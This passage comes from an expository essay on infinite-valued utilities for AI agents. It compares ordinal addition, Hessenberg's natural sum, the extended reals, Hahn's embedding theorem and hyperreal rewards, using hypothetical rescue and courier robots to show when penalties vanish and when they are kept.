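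When two ordinals in Cantor normal form are added, the highest power of ω in the right-hand ordinal removes every lower power from the left-hand one.

| Sum | Result | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + ω | ω | 5 |
| ω + 5 | ω + 5 | nothing |
| (ω + 7) + ω·3 | ω·4 | 7 |
| ω + ω² | ω² | ω |
| (ω² + ω·4 + 7) + ω·2 | ω² + ω·6 | 7 |

Absorption also occurs between infinite ordinals. ω + ω² equals ω², just as 5 + ω equals ω, so an agent with many tiers of utility can lose a value from any tier except the top one.

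### Values that depend on the order of events

Suppose the rescue robot adds up values in the order events happen. If it saves a life and then earns 5, its total is ω + 5. If it earns 5 and then saves a life, its total is 5 + ω, which equals ω. The total therefore depends on the order of the events, whereas a two-tier list scores them as (1, 5) in either order.

One might think that the robot is right to save the life first. But its preference has nothing to do with urgency. If the rescue can't take place until next year, the robot is indifferent between earning a million in the meantime and earning nothing, because both plans total ω. Over a longer history, suppose it earns 5, saves someone, earns 3, saves someone else and earns 2. The total is

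5 + ω + 3 + ω + 2 = ω·2 + 2.

Only earnings after the last rescue count, so a robot that is sure of another rescue ahead has no reason to collect earnings before it.

In an ordinal sum, later terms can absorb earlier ones, but not the reverse. If β is less than γ, then α + β is always less than α + γ, so a shared past never changes which of two futures is better, although a shared future can erase the difference between two pasts. The robot can therefore forget what it has already done and still rank its remaining plans correctly by their ordinal totals, but those totals leave out some of what it is about to do.

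Programmers could also introduce the opposite error without noticing. With real numbers, it makes no difference whether code updates a running total as "total + new value" or "new value + total". With ordinals, the first version loses earnings that come before a rescue, and the second loses those that come after it. Grouping doesn't affect the result, since (α + β) + γ always equals α + (β + γ). The natural sum, another way to add ordinals, gives the same result in either order and keeps the 5.

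Endless histories cause a separate problem. Any finite amount of earnings is worth less than a life, but if the robot earns 1 at every step forever, its total is 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω, the value of one life. If it saves one person and then earns 1 at every step forever, it reaches ω + ω, the same as saving two people and stopping. An endless stream of twos also totals ω, so the robot gains nothing by earning faster.

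*The Archimedean trap* (2020) uses an infinite reward to argue that real-valued rewards can mislead a learning agent. Its environment has two buttons. The red button gives a reward of 1 on every press. The blue button gives ω on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and all later powers of two, and 0 on every other press. An agent that understands these rewards should keep pressing blue, however long the waits become. If ω is replaced with 1,000,000, the agent learns to prefer red after blue press 1,048,576, because the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away and pressing red that many times gives more than 1,000,000. A designer could make the blue rewards grow with the waits, but the paper objects that this amounts to writing the correct actions into the rewards by hand, which is feasible only in an environment simple enough to understand completely.

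The example makes the same point as the courier's finite penalty, which a large enough R always outweighed. It supports using some kind of infinite value, but not ordinals in particular, since a list with blue rewards in the top tier would work as well. Ordinal addition even weakens the argument slightly, because an agent that presses red forever collects ω, the same as it would get from a single blue reward. And since k + ω = ω for every whole number k, pressing red a billion times before starting on blue doesn't change the agent's total.

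### Why penalties disappear

The smallest ordinal is 0, and α + β is never less than α or β, so adding a value can never make an outcome worse. A penalty therefore has to be subtracted, and because the order of addition matters, there are two ways to subtract.

The first is to remove the penalty from the end of the total. Deducting 5 from ω would require an ordinal γ with γ + 5 = ω. No such ordinal exists, because γ + 5 comes immediately after γ + 4, while ω has no immediate predecessor. Deducting 5 from ω + 7 does work and gives ω + 2. So the robot can lose what it has earned since its last rescue, but once that is gone, further deductions are undefined.

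The other way is to remove the penalty from the front by solving 5 + γ = ω. The solution is γ = ω, so the fine leaves the robot's total unchanged. The Stanford notes list subtraction from the front among the basic facts of ordinal arithmetic because it has exactly one answer whenever the total is at least as large as the deduction. Mathlib defines α − β this way, and sets it to 0 if β is greater than α. Under this definition, ω − 1,000,000 is ω, and even (ω + 5) − 5 is ω + 5, although the total contains a 5 that the fine could have removed.

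By the absorption rule, subtracting β from the front of α has no effect exactly when β + α = α, which means β·ω is at most α. A robot that has earned 12 and pays a fine of 5 drops to 7. If it has also saved one life, neither that fine nor any other finite fine lowers its total, so it can break as many windows as it likes without losing utility. The designers gave human life an infinite value so that money could not outweigh it, but that value also cancels every minor penalty.

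Making the penalty itself infinite doesn't help. Suppose the courier robot loses ω for causing the specified harm. If it earns a whole number R on the trip, the trip's value is R − ω, which Mathlib's rule sets to 0. A safe trip that earns nothing is also worth 0, so the robot is indifferent between that trip and one that is certain to cause the harm.

The designers could avoid subtraction altogether by rewarding the absence of harm. A safe trip that earns 10 is then worth ω + 10, and a harmful trip that earns R is worth R. This ranks single trips correctly, but now every safe trip adds an ω, and absorption spreads. A hundred safe trips that earn 10 each come to

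(ω + 10)·100 = ω·100 + 10,

with only the last trip's earnings left. The robot would be equally content to work the first 99 trips for nothing.

Rewarding the absence of harm also requires a maximum number of harms. If at most N can happen and h do happen, the designers can score the outcome as ω·(N − h) plus earnings. But if the number has no upper bound and each further harm makes things worse, no ordinal-valued utility can represent the preference. The values of zero harms, one harm, two harms and so on would have to decrease forever, and the ordinals contain no infinite decreasing sequence. The problem arises even when there is no risk and the harms are not infinitely important, such as scratches on a door. The ordinary numbers −1, −2, −3 and so on can represent the same preference.

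### Half of ω

Expected utility multiplies each value by its probability, so if saving a life is worth ω to a robot, an even chance of saving one should be worth half of ω. No ordinal x satisfies x + x = ω, because x + x is finite if x is finite and at least ω·2 if x is ω or more. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which seeks precise values for infinite prospects, rejects the ordinals for a similar reason, namely that they generalise the whole numbers and lack too much of the structure of the reals.

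Ordinals can be divided with a remainder, as whole numbers can. Mathlib defines α/β as the ordinal q for which α = β·q + r, with r less than β. But 2·ω = ω, so ω/2 = ω, and likewise ω/1,000 = ω. A robot that valued a rescue at ω and used this division to discount for probability would value a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving someone as highly as a certain rescue.

The robot could try to avoid fractions by counting cases. A fair coin has two equally likely results, so the robot could add the values for heads and tails and compare the sum with two copies of a sure outcome. This gives sensible answers for a bet on a single rescue. If heads brings a rescue worth ω and tails brings 0, the sum is ω, which is less than the ω·2 of a certain rescue and more than two copies of any finite amount.

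Absorption returns when the utilities include earnings. Suppose the robot will save a life whatever it does, and can choose between a sure 1 and a coin flip that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails. Two copies of the sure option add up to (ω + 1) + (ω + 1) = ω·2 + 1. If the robot lists heads first, the flip adds up to (ω + 10) + ω = ω·2, so the robot prefers the sure 1. If it lists tails first, the flip adds up to ω + (ω + 10) = ω·2 + 10, so it prefers the flip. Its preference depends only on the order in which it lists two results that can't both happen.

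The robot could instead average the coefficients in Cantor normal form, so that an even chance of ω becomes half a unit in the top tier. This works, but the result is no longer an ordinal, because an ordinal's coefficients must be whole numbers. The result is the list (0.5, 0), so the robot is now using a lexicographic utility function.

### The single infinity of the extended reals

Most programming languages provide a simpler infinite value. The extended reals consist of the real numbers together with ∞ and −∞. For any real number c, both ∞ + c and ∞ − c equal ∞, and so does p × ∞ for any probability p above zero. The expression ∞ − ∞ is undefined.

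| Operation | Ordinals | Extended reals |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 5 after an infinite value | ω + 5, greater than ω | ∞ |
| Gain 5 before an infinite value | ω | ∞ |
| Deduct 5 from an infinite value | ω from the front, no answer from the end | ∞ |
| Add two infinite values | ω·2, greater than ω | ∞ |
| Take half of an infinite value | no answer | ∞ |

In the extended reals, adding a finite amount to infinity gives infinity in either order, so the order of addition no longer matters. But adding infinity to infinity also gives infinity, so if saving one person has infinite value, saving two is worth no more. *Evaluating the Infinite* objects that having only one positive infinity forces all infinitely valuable things to be equal in value.

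An infinite utility can now be multiplied by a probability, but the result is the same for every positive probability. A robot that can certainly save someone is indifferent between doing so and attempting the rescue only if a coin lands heads, since 0.5 × ∞ = ∞. This violates the independence axiom, which lexicographic utilities satisfy. Saving a life is better than doing nothing, so independence requires that saving a life for certain be better than a 50% chance of saving a life and a 50% chance of doing nothing, but here the two have equal utility.

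An agent can face an infinite expected value even if its designers assign only finite values. In the St Petersburg gamble, a prize of 2ⁿ has probability 1/2ⁿ for every positive whole number n. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. *Evaluating the Infinite* notes that a 50% chance of playing the gamble, or a version with every prize doubled, has the same infinite expectation, so expected value doesn't distinguish them from the original gamble.

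For the courier, the designers might set the utility of harm at −∞. Route A, which has no chance of harm, is then worth 10, and route B is worth −∞ however large R is. The robot takes route A, as its designers wanted. But if route A is closed, the robot is indifferent between a route with a 0.0009 chance of harm and one with a 0.5 chance, because both are worth −∞. With a two-tier list, it would take the safer one. On real streets every route has some chance of harm, so a robot with this utility function would have no reason to prefer any journey to any other.

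If the robot also values saving a life at ∞, a route with some chance of a rescue and some chance of the harm has the expected value ∞ − ∞. Standard floating-point arithmetic evaluates this as "not a number", and any greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is false. A program that checks the routes in order and keeps the best so far will therefore choose such a route if it is first on the list and never choose it if it comes later.

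## Additions that keep every penalty

Some penalties disappear under ordinary ordinal addition, and nearly all of them disappear in the extended reals. A designer who wants infinite values without these losses can first specify how utilities should add and then look for numbers that add that way.

### Five requirements

Let a ⊕ b stand for the sum of two utilities a and b under some rule still to be chosen. Assume that grouping makes no difference and that adding 0 changes nothing. The rule should also satisfy five requirements:

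- Indifference to order: a ⊕ b = b ⊕ a.
- Strict increase: if a is greater than b, then a ⊕ c is greater than b ⊕ c, and c ⊕ a is greater than c ⊕ b.
- Cancellation: if a ⊕ c = b ⊕ c, or c ⊕ a = c ⊕ b, then a = b.
- Negatives: every a has an opposite, −a, with a ⊕ (−a) = 0.
- Multiplication by probabilities: for every probability p there is a value p·a, and the shares add up, so that half of a plus half of a is a.

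Designers can still account for timing when the order of addition doesn't affect the total. If an early rescue is better than a late one, they can give it a higher value before adding.

Strict increase rules out absorption in two lines:

If a > 0, then a ⊕ b > 0 ⊕ b.
But 0 ⊕ b = b, so a ⊕ b > b.

The same argument with a below 0 shows that a penalty always lowers the total, however large the total is.

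Lipparini (2025) points out in *Monotone infinitary operations on ordinals (extended version)* that if raising a term never lowers the sum, then an addition of ordinals has cancellation exactly when it is strictly increasing. When a term rises, the sum either rises or stays the same, and cancellation prevents it from staying the same.

Negatives are also incompatible with absorption. In ordinary ordinal addition, 5 + ω = ω. If the ordinals included a value −ω, adding it to the right of both sides would give 5 = 0. Designers therefore have to change the addition before they can introduce negatives.

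### The natural sum

Gerhard Hessenberg published a suitable addition in 1906, called the natural sum and written ⊕ from here on. The natural sum of two ordinals is found by writing both in Cantor normal form and adding the coefficients of each power of ω, with a coefficient of zero for any missing power.

Suppose the rescue robot saves two people and earns 3 on Monday, then saves one person and earns 4 on Tuesday. The ordinary sum and the natural sum of the two days are

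(ω·2 + 3) + (ω + 4) = ω·3 + 4
(ω·2 + 3) ⊕ (ω + 4) = ω·3 + 7.

Monday's earnings disappear from the first total but remain in the second. The order of the days doesn't affect the natural sum, because it adds whole-number coefficients, which can be added in any order. The natural sum is also strictly increasing. If one ordinal is greater than another, it has the larger coefficient at the highest power where they differ, and adding the same ordinal to both preserves that difference. Hessenberg called the sum "natural" partly because it allows cancellation, meaning that the total and either term determine the other term.

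The natural sum therefore meets the first three requirements, and it lets us subtract some fines. A robot that earned 12 and saved someone has ω + 12, whichever it did first. A fine of 5 leaves it with ω + 7, the only value γ for which γ ⊕ 5 = ω + 12. But we still can't subtract 5 from ω, because γ ⊕ 5 always has a finite part of at least 5 and ω has none. There is also no half of ω, because x ⊕ x has an even coefficient on every power of ω, while ω itself has a coefficient of 1.

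Any strictly increasing addition of ordinals gives totals at least as large as the natural sum. Lipparini credits this result to Toulmin and gives a proof. For example, if ⊕ is such an addition, the totals 0 ⊕ 0, 0 ⊕ 1, 0 ⊕ 2 and so on keep rising, so 0 ⊕ ω is at least ω. Then 1 ⊕ ω is greater than that, so it is at least ω + 1, and after four more steps 5 ⊕ ω is at least ω + 5, which is the natural sum of 5 and ω.

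### Repeated values and the natural product

The natural product, written ⊗ here, multiplies two ordinals as if they were polynomials in ω, adding exponents by the natural sum. For example, (ω + 2) ⊗ (ω + 2) is ω² + ω·4 + 4, whereas the ordinary product is ω² + ω·2 + 2.

*Intermediate arithmetic operations on ordinal numbers* (Altman, 2015) studies a third product, which Ernst Jacobsthal introduced in 1909. This product adds copies of the first ordinal by the natural sum, one at a time, and takes a limit whenever the number of copies reaches a limit ordinal. For the same example, it gives ω² + ω·2 + 4. It is never smaller than the ordinary product and never larger than the natural one.

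The differences matter for an agent that repeats a job, such as the courier when each safe trip is worth ω + 10.

| Product | 100 trips worth ω + 10 each | ω trips worth ω + 10 each |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ω·100 + 10 | ω² |
| Jacobsthal's | ω·100 + 1,000 | ω² |
| Natural | ω·100 + 1,000 | ω² + ω·10 |

For any finite number of trips, Jacobsthal's product and the natural product are equal, and both include all the earnings. For an infinite number of trips, Jacobsthal's product is the limit of the running totals, in which the earnings disappear. The natural product still includes the earnings, but it no longer equals that limit.

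Altman also proves that no exponentiation to go with natural addition and multiplication satisfies even a short list of modest laws. This does not matter here, because expected utility needs only addition and multiplication by probabilities.

### Commutative sums that still absorb

*Generalized Sums of Linear Orders* (Díaz Ramos, Ervin and Shelah, 2025) shows that an addition can give the same result in either order and still lose penalties. Indifference to order does fix the most visible fault of ordinary ordinal addition, which is that 5 + ω differs from ω + 5.

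Adding two ordinals α and β can be treated as merging a sequence of length α with one of length β, keeping the order within each, and measuring the length of the result. Ordinary addition puts the whole second sequence after the first, but there are other ways to merge. For example, merging five items with a sequence of length ω can give any length from ω to ω + 5, depending on how many of the five come after the entire infinite sequence. Items placed earlier don't increase the length. Any two ordinals have only finitely many possible results, and the largest is always the natural sum.

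A rule for addition has to choose one result for every pair of ordinals. Díaz Ramos and his co-authors found many rules that are indifferent to both order and grouping, and several of them absorb values:

- The "lcm sum" adds the finite parts but takes the larger coefficient for each infinite power. If a robot saves three people on Monday and two on Tuesday, its total is ω·3, so Tuesday's rescues add nothing.
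- The "min sum" splits each ordinal into ω·α′ and a finite remainder. If the infinite parts differ, the sum is simply the larger ordinal, so 5 and ω make ω in either order. If they are the same, it keeps one copy and adds the remainders. Two rescues are then worth no more than one. This rule always gives the smallest possible merge.
- A third rule compares the highest powers of the two ordinals. If they are the same, it adds their coefficients and moves on to the remaining terms. If they differ, it discards whatever is left of the ordinal with the lower power. Two rescues make ω·2, as they should, but ω plus 1 and ω plus 2 are both ω.

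The third rule could easily mislead a designer because it counts lives correctly and never depends on order, so it would pass a test of either property. But under this rule, a robot that has saved someone gains nothing from a separate payment of 1, 2 or a million. A test for strict increase would find this fault.

The natural sum is also the only one of these rules that is strictly increasing. No merge is longer than the natural sum, and no strictly increasing addition gives less than it, so a strictly increasing rule that merges sequences must always equal the natural sum. Rules that don't merge sequences can give larger sums. Díaz Ramos and colleagues mention one that adds an extra 1 whenever it combines two values above zero. It is strictly increasing and doesn't depend on order or grouping, but it makes 1 plus 1 equal 3. A robot using this rule would get a bonus of 1 each time it added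 an entry above zero to a total above zero.

The natural sum avoids absorption, but its total can't be read as a history in order of time, as the robot's ordinary total could. Díaz Ramos and his co-authors prove that, for linear orders in general, the only associative sums that keep both sequences in unbroken blocks are ordinary addition and its reverse (leaving aside rules that give different answers for differently labelled copies of the same sequence). The natural sum splits the sequences up. To combine ω·2 + 3 with ω + 4, it puts the three infinite blocks first and the seven single items after them. The robot's natural total therefore shows only how much it has in each tier.

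### Endless histories

The natural sum works for any finite number of terms. For an infinite sequence, *An infinite natural sum* (2015) defines the sum as the smallest ordinal that is at least as large as every running total. An infinite sequence of ones and an infinite sequence of twos then both sum to ω, as they do under ordinary ordinal addition.

With ⊕, the total of an endless sum also depends on how its terms are grouped. Altman gives the example 1 ⊕ (1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ …), which equals ω + 1, although the same sum without brackets equals ω. A robot that adds today's 1 to the total of all later days gets a different answer from one that starts the endless total today. Ordinary addition gives both robots the same answer because it absorbs the first 1 (1 + ω = ω).

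A cleverer definition can't fully solve this. Lipparini compares these streams of earnings:

(2, 2, 2, 2, …)
(1, 2, 2, 2, …)
(1, 1, 2, 2, …)
(1, 1, 1, 2, …)

Each stream is worse than the one before it at one step and the same at every other step. If addition were strictly increasing, their totals would decrease forever, which is impossible for ordinals. So an addition that gives every infinite sequence of ordinals an ordinal total cannot be strictly increasing.

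Larger number systems permit endless descents, but Lipparini's second argument hardly depends on ordinals. Suppose deleting a step worth 0 and moving the later steps forward doesn't change the total. Then (0, 2, 2, 2, …) has the same total as (2, 2, 2, 2, …), even though the robot gets 2 less at the first step. Designers of an agent with an endless future therefore have to let a step worth 0 change the total, let some losses leave the total unchanged, or leave even this simple stream without a total.

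Lipparini's own operation is meant to limit lost values, though it still loses some. Raising a term always raises the total if only finitely many other terms were larger than its original value. If a robot earns 1 at every step, raising one step to 5 raises its total, but cutting one step to 0 does not lower it. This is a good approximation to Hessenberg's aim in mathematics, but it is the opposite of what a designer of penalties needs, because the total reflects a single large gain but not a single loss.

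### Negative coefficients

Allowing negative coefficients makes room for penalties of any size. With two tiers, the values are then ω·a + b, where a and b can be any integers. Addition is still coefficient by coefficient, and the larger of two values is still the one with the larger coefficient at the highest power of ω where they differ.

The same construction turns whole numbers into integers. Each new value is a difference α − β between two ordinals, and α − β equals γ − δ when α ⊕ δ = γ ⊕ β. Cancellation ensures that different ordinals remain different. The third merging rule would fail here because it makes ω plus 1 equal to ω plus 2, so subtracting ω would make 1 equal to 2.

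Suppose a robot gains ω for saving a life and loses 5 for each window it breaks. After breaking one window, its total is ω − 5, which is less than ω but greater than every whole number. After breaking a million, its total is ω − 5,000,000. Every broken window lowers the total, but no finite number of them cancels the value of the life saved.

The courier robot can now lose ω for causing its specified harm once and ω·2 for causing it twice. A trip that causes one harm and earns R is worth R − ω, which is below 0 for every finite R. The designers no longer need to know the maximum number of harms in advance, because the values −ω, −ω·2, −ω·3 and so on can keep falling.

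These values are not ordinals and are not well-ordered. Among the ordinals, ω is the smallest value above every whole number, but here ω − 1 and ω − 2 are also above every whole number. Subtracting 1 from any value above every whole number gives a smaller one that is still above them all, so there is no smallest such value. An endless stream of ones therefore no longer has a total of ω, because that total was the smallest value at least as large as 1, 2, 3 and so on.

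### Real coefficients

Expected utilities need fractions. *Small extensions of abelian ordered groups* (2020) uses a standard construction, the divisible hull, which adds just enough new values for every value to be divisible by every whole number. Applied to the integer coefficients, it gives rational ones, and half of ω becomes ω·0.5. This is enough for all rational probabilities. Allowing any real coefficient covers irrational ones too, and the rule for two tiers is

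p·(ω·a + b) = ω·(p·a) + p·b.

This settles the rescue robot's choice between a sure 1 and a coin flip for 10 or nothing when it will save a life either way. The flip is now worth 0.5·(ω + 10) ⊕ 0.5·ω = ω + 5, whichever order the terms are added in, and the sure option is worth ω + 1, so the robot takes the flip.

For the courier, route A is worth 10. Route B, with its 0.001 chance of harm, is worth R − ω·0.001, which is less than 10 however large R is. Route D earns nothing and has a 0.0009 chance of harm, so it is worth −ω·0.0009. These three routes therefore rank A, D, B, the same order as with the two-tier lists.

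That is no coincidence. If one writes ω·a + b as the list (a, b), adding two values means adding the lists, multiplying by a probability means multiplying both entries, and the larger value is the one whose list ranks higher lexicographically. With d tiers, the value

ω^(d−1)·a₁ + … + ω·a_(d−1) + a_d

corresponds to the list (a₁, …, a_d) in the same way. The two systems differ only in notation. An agent that uses them makes the same choices, so everything that holds for lexicographic utilities holds for these values.

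The natural product gives the new notation an operation beyond adding and averaging lists. With three or more tiers, one can multiply ω by ω to get ω². The agent has no use for this operation, because calculating expected utility involves multiplying utilities by probabilities, never by each other.

### Hahn's embedding theorem

Hahn's embedding theorem largely rules out using a more exotic number system to avoid lists. The theorem concerns linearly ordered abelian groups, which are sets of values that can be completely ranked and can be added in any order and grouping. Each group has a zero and a negative for every value, and adding the same value to both sides of a comparison preserves the ranking. Examples include the real numbers and the integer and real versions of ω·a + b.

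*A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) states the theorem that every such group has the same structure as part of a system of lexicographically ordered lists of real numbers. The positions in these lists can form any linearly ordered set M, so there may be infinitely many tiers. The non-zero entries in each list must occupy a well-ordered set of positions, so any two different lists have a first position where they differ, and the lexicographic order can compare them.

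*Tropical adic spaces I* (2022) gives a version that also identifies the tiers. Two positive values belong to the same Archimedean class if enough copies of either one exceed the other. For the courier, earnings of 10 and 1,000 belong to one class, and ω and ω·2 to another. The theorem can use the classes themselves as the positions in the lists, so pairs of real numbers are enough for two classes, and lists of d real numbers are enough for d classes. With only one class, this is an older theorem of Hölder's, which *The Amalgamation Property for automorphisms of ordered abelian groups* (2022) also states. The values then behave like ordinary real numbers under addition, and a large enough reward outweighs any penalty.

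The theorem shows why infinitely many tiers can require more than extra coefficients. The agent that cares only about the number of alarms has tiers that descend forever, but the exponents in Cantor normal form are ordinals, which can't descend forever, whatever their coefficients. In Hahn's system, one can let M be the whole numbers and put the probability of exactly m alarms at position m. Equivalently, one can value m alarms at ω^(−m), so that zero alarms are worth 1, one alarm is worth 1/ω and two are worth 1/ω².

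The theorem applies even if designers don't include negatives from the start. If their addition is strictly increasing and doesn't depend on order or grouping, it has cancellation, and they can construct the negatives as formal differences, as with the natural sum. No real event needs to have the value −ω. The theorem does require a complete ranking, so it doesn't apply if an agent can't compare some pairs of values.

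Hahn's theorem starts from addition, while Hausner's starts from preferences over lotteries. The two overlap for rational probabilities. If x ⊕ x = y in the original system, then adding x's list to itself gives y's list, so x's list is half of y's. The same holds for thirds and other fractions. Preserving addition doesn't guarantee this for irrational probabilities, which Hausner's theorem covers directly.

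| Addition | Indifferent to order | Strictly increasing | Cancellation | Negatives | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ordinal sum | no | only in the second term | only of a shared first term | no | no |
| Lcm sum | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Min sum | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Natural sum | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Natural sum, integer coefficients | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
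| Natural sum, real coefficients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The hyperreals and the surreals also meet all five requirements. Altman notes that, on the ordinals, surreal addition and multiplication are the natural sum and product.

The natural sum, Jacobsthal's product and the generalised sums come from pure mathematics, and nobody appears to have tried them under those names in a built agent. Lipparini lists uses of the infinite versions in topology and logic, such as measuring the complexity of infinitely long formulas, but remarks that such uses are very few. The finite natural sum would be easy to program. Each ordinal below ω^ω can be written as a finite list of whole-number coefficients, and the natural sum adds two such lists position by position. Any agent that keeps whole-number rewards in ranked tiers and totals each tier separately is already computing natural sums.

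## Hyperreal and surreal utilities

The natural sum with real coefficients keeps every penalty, but an agent that uses it makes the same choices as an agent with ranked lists. The hyperreals and the surreals are larger number systems that contain ω as well as numbers such as 1/ω, √ω and ω^ω, and they allow division by anything except zero. Samuel Alexander's *The Archimedean trap* gives a reason to use such numbers. It argues that real-valued rewards are unsuitable for some tasks that a generally intelligent agent should be able to attempt.

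### Tasks with an endless ladder of results

He considers tasks with an endless series of possible results, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, each significantly better than the one before, and a further result y that is significantly better than every xᵢ. Songs might be like this, if one song were far more beautiful than every song in an endless series of improvements. For a robotic surgeon, the results might get worse instead, with each procedure significantly worse than the last but still significantly better than killing the patient.

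Alexander also gives a mathematical example, since one could doubt that songs or operations form such a ladder. Let x₀ be Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and form each later theory by adding an axiom that the previous theory is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so each theory is strictly stronger than the one before. Let y be Peano arithmetic plus an axiom that all these theories together are consistent. An agent's task could then be to write theories, with more reward for stronger ones. To meet the objection that no program can judge the strength of theories in general, Alexander suggests limiting the task to theories of arithmetic that come with a proof of their consistency from the usual axioms of set theory.

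Suppose a designer wants significantly better results to earn significantly higher rewards. One reward counts as significantly less than another if it is lower by at least r, where r is any fixed positive real number. By Alexander's generalised Archimedean lemma, if each number in an infinite sequence of real numbers is significantly less than the next, then for every real number y, some member of the sequence exceeds y by at least r.

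To prove this, suppose it is false for some y. Then every member of the sequence is below y + r, so the sequence has a least upper bound z. Since z − r is less than z, it isn't an upper bound, so some xᵢ is above it. The next member is at least r higher, so it is above z, which contradicts the choice of z. The ordinary Archimedean property is the special case where xᵢ is i × r. The general version doesn't use multiplication, so it also makes sense for songs and theories, which have no arithmetic.

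Real rewards therefore can't separate successive rungs of the ladder by at least r and also keep y above every rung. Alexander adds that a generally intelligent agent should be able to understand and attempt such a task, even if it does badly. He concludes that traditional reinforcement learning, with its real-valued rewards, probably won't lead to artificial general intelligence. He answers readers who find the task contrived by pointing out that mathematicians also use contrived programs to prove that no program can always tell whether another will halt.

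### Dropping the fixed gap

The lemma depends on the fixed gap r. Without it, real-valued rewards can represent the order of all the xᵢ and y. For example, we can give each xᵢ a reward of i/(i + 1), which produces 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and give y a reward of 1, which is greater than all of them.

Rational numbers can also represent the order of any countable ordinal, meaning one with no more positions below it than there are whole numbers. We can list the positions in any order and assign each a rational number in turn. At every stage only finitely many positions have numbers, so there is always an unused rational above them, below them or between any two, wherever the new position belongs. Ordinary rewards can therefore rank results even when the ordering places one infinite sequence after another.

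Alexander accepts that real-valued rewards can preserve the order, but he points out that the rewards on the ladder must then converge, so those of high rungs become almost indistinguishable. With the rewards above, x₁₀₀ and x₁₀₁ differ by only about 0.0001, and a small measurement error could reverse them.

Exact rewards with shrinking gaps lead to the right choice when an agent chooses once between guaranteed results, because only the order of the rewards matters. They can lead to the wrong choice when the agent adds or averages them. Producing x₁ three times earns 1.5, which is more than the reward for producing y once. This is wrong if no number of x₁ results should add up to y. An even chance of y or x₀ is worth 1/2, which is less than the 2/3 for a guaranteed x₂. This is wrong if any chance of y should be better than any xₙ.

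But neither requirement follows from the ladder. Someone could consider y significantly better than every xᵢ and still prefer a guaranteed x₂ to a one-in-a-million chance of y. The fixed gap adds a claim about how much better each result is, and for gambles that claim amounts to rejecting continuity. Alexander's red and blue button example is therefore more persuasive than the songs, since its agent has to add up rewards over time.

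His last premise is also questionable, because an agent may be able to attempt a task even if its rewards don't measure every possible result. Training involves only finitely many results, and rewards can rise by a fixed amount r at each rung of any finite part of the ladder. With rungs x₀ to x₉₉, for example, the reward for xᵢ can be i × r and the reward for y can be 100 × r. An agent could learn from such examples to recognise stronger theories, including ones it never saw in training. The argument is stronger against using real-valued rewards to define the agent's goal completely than against using them in training.

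### Alexander's two remedies

One of Alexander's two suggestions for avoiding the lemma is preference-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives no numerical rewards and instead learns which of two actions, or sequences of actions, is better. But comparisons between guaranteed outcomes don't determine how the agent should rank gambles, so the comparisons would have to include gambles as well.

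The other remedy is to take rewards from a non-Archimedean number system. The most concrete one that Alexander considers is the formal Laurent series. In terms of ω, each is a sum of real multiples of powers of ω, such as

5ω − 2 + 3/ω + 4/ω² + …

A series may have infinitely many descending powers of ω, but it must have a highest one. Two series are compared lexicographically, starting with the coefficients of the highest power. A surgeon's reward for killing a patient could then be −ω.

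In the sequence 1, ω, ω², ω³ and so on, each term is infinitely larger than the last. No Laurent series is larger than all of these terms, because each series has a highest power of ω. Alexander notes that mathematical theories, ordered by strength, include sequences of this kind with stronger theories above every term. The hyperreals and the surreals also contain numbers larger than every term in this sequence.

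### Hyperreals as sequences

A hyperreal number is an infinite sequence of real numbers, together with a rule for deciding when two sequences stand for the same number. The sequence 5, 5, 5, … stands for the ordinary number 5, and 1, 2, 3, … stands for an infinite number that mathematicians also write as ω. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division work position by position:

ω = (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, …)
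ω − 5 = (−4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, …)
ω/2 = (0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, …)

The sequence for ω − 5 is 5 lower than the sequence for ω at every position, so ω − 5 is less than ω. Adding ω/2 to itself gives 1, 2, 3, …, which is ω, so ω/2 is half of ω. The ordinals include neither ω − 5 nor ω/2. Both are infinite, so this ω is not the smallest infinite number.

Comparing ω with 5 is less simple, because ω is smaller at the first four positions, equal at the fifth and larger afterwards. The rule for such cases is a free ultrafilter, which classifies some sets of positions as "large" under these conditions:

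- A set that contains all but finitely many positions is large.
- Of any set and its complement, exactly one is large.
- A set that contains a large set is large.
- The positions that two large sets have in common also form a large set.

Two sequences stand for the same hyperreal if they agree on a large set of positions, and one hyperreal is greater than another if its sequence is greater on a large set. So ω is greater than 5 and, by the same reasoning, greater than every real number. Alexander and Pedersen, in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, compare this to an election in which the positions are voters, the large sets are majorities, and no single voter always decides the result.

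The conditions allow many choices of which sets count as large. For instance, the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … equals 1 if the odd positions form a large set and 0 if the even positions do. Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that none can be constructed explicitly. Alexander therefore doubts that hyperreal rewards will ever be useful in practice.

The choice of ultrafilter makes no difference for the courier robot. Suppose the harm is worth −ω. Route A is worth 10, and route B, with its 0.001 chance of harm, is worth R − 0.001ω. The nth term of route B's sequence is R − 0.001n, which is the expected utility of route B for a robot with a finite penalty of n. If R is 20, route B is worth more than route A at the first 9,999 positions, the same at position 10,000, and less at every later position. If R is a million, route B is worth less than route A after position 999,990,000.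 For any R, route A is worth more at all but finitely many positions, so the robot takes route A.

A hyperreal penalty of ω therefore gives the same choice as every sufficiently large finite penalty. Route D still falls between routes A and B.

Hyperreal arithmetic has no absorption because of the transfer principle, which *Evaluating the Infinite* describes as its key property. Under this principle, every first-order statement that is true of the real numbers is also true of the hyperreals. A first-order statement can be about all numbers or about some number, but not about sets of numbers. "If a is greater than 0, then a + b is greater than b" is a first-order statement, so adding a positive amount always raises a total and a penalty always lowers it. The existence of least upper bounds is a claim about sets and doesn't carry over.

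### Agents that are bound to break a rule

Alexander and Pedersen use hyperreals to measure agents rather than to reward them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a theoretical measure of intelligence that averages an agent's expected total reward over all suitable computable environments. An environment whose shortest program has length K gets a weight of 2^(−K), so simple environments count for more.

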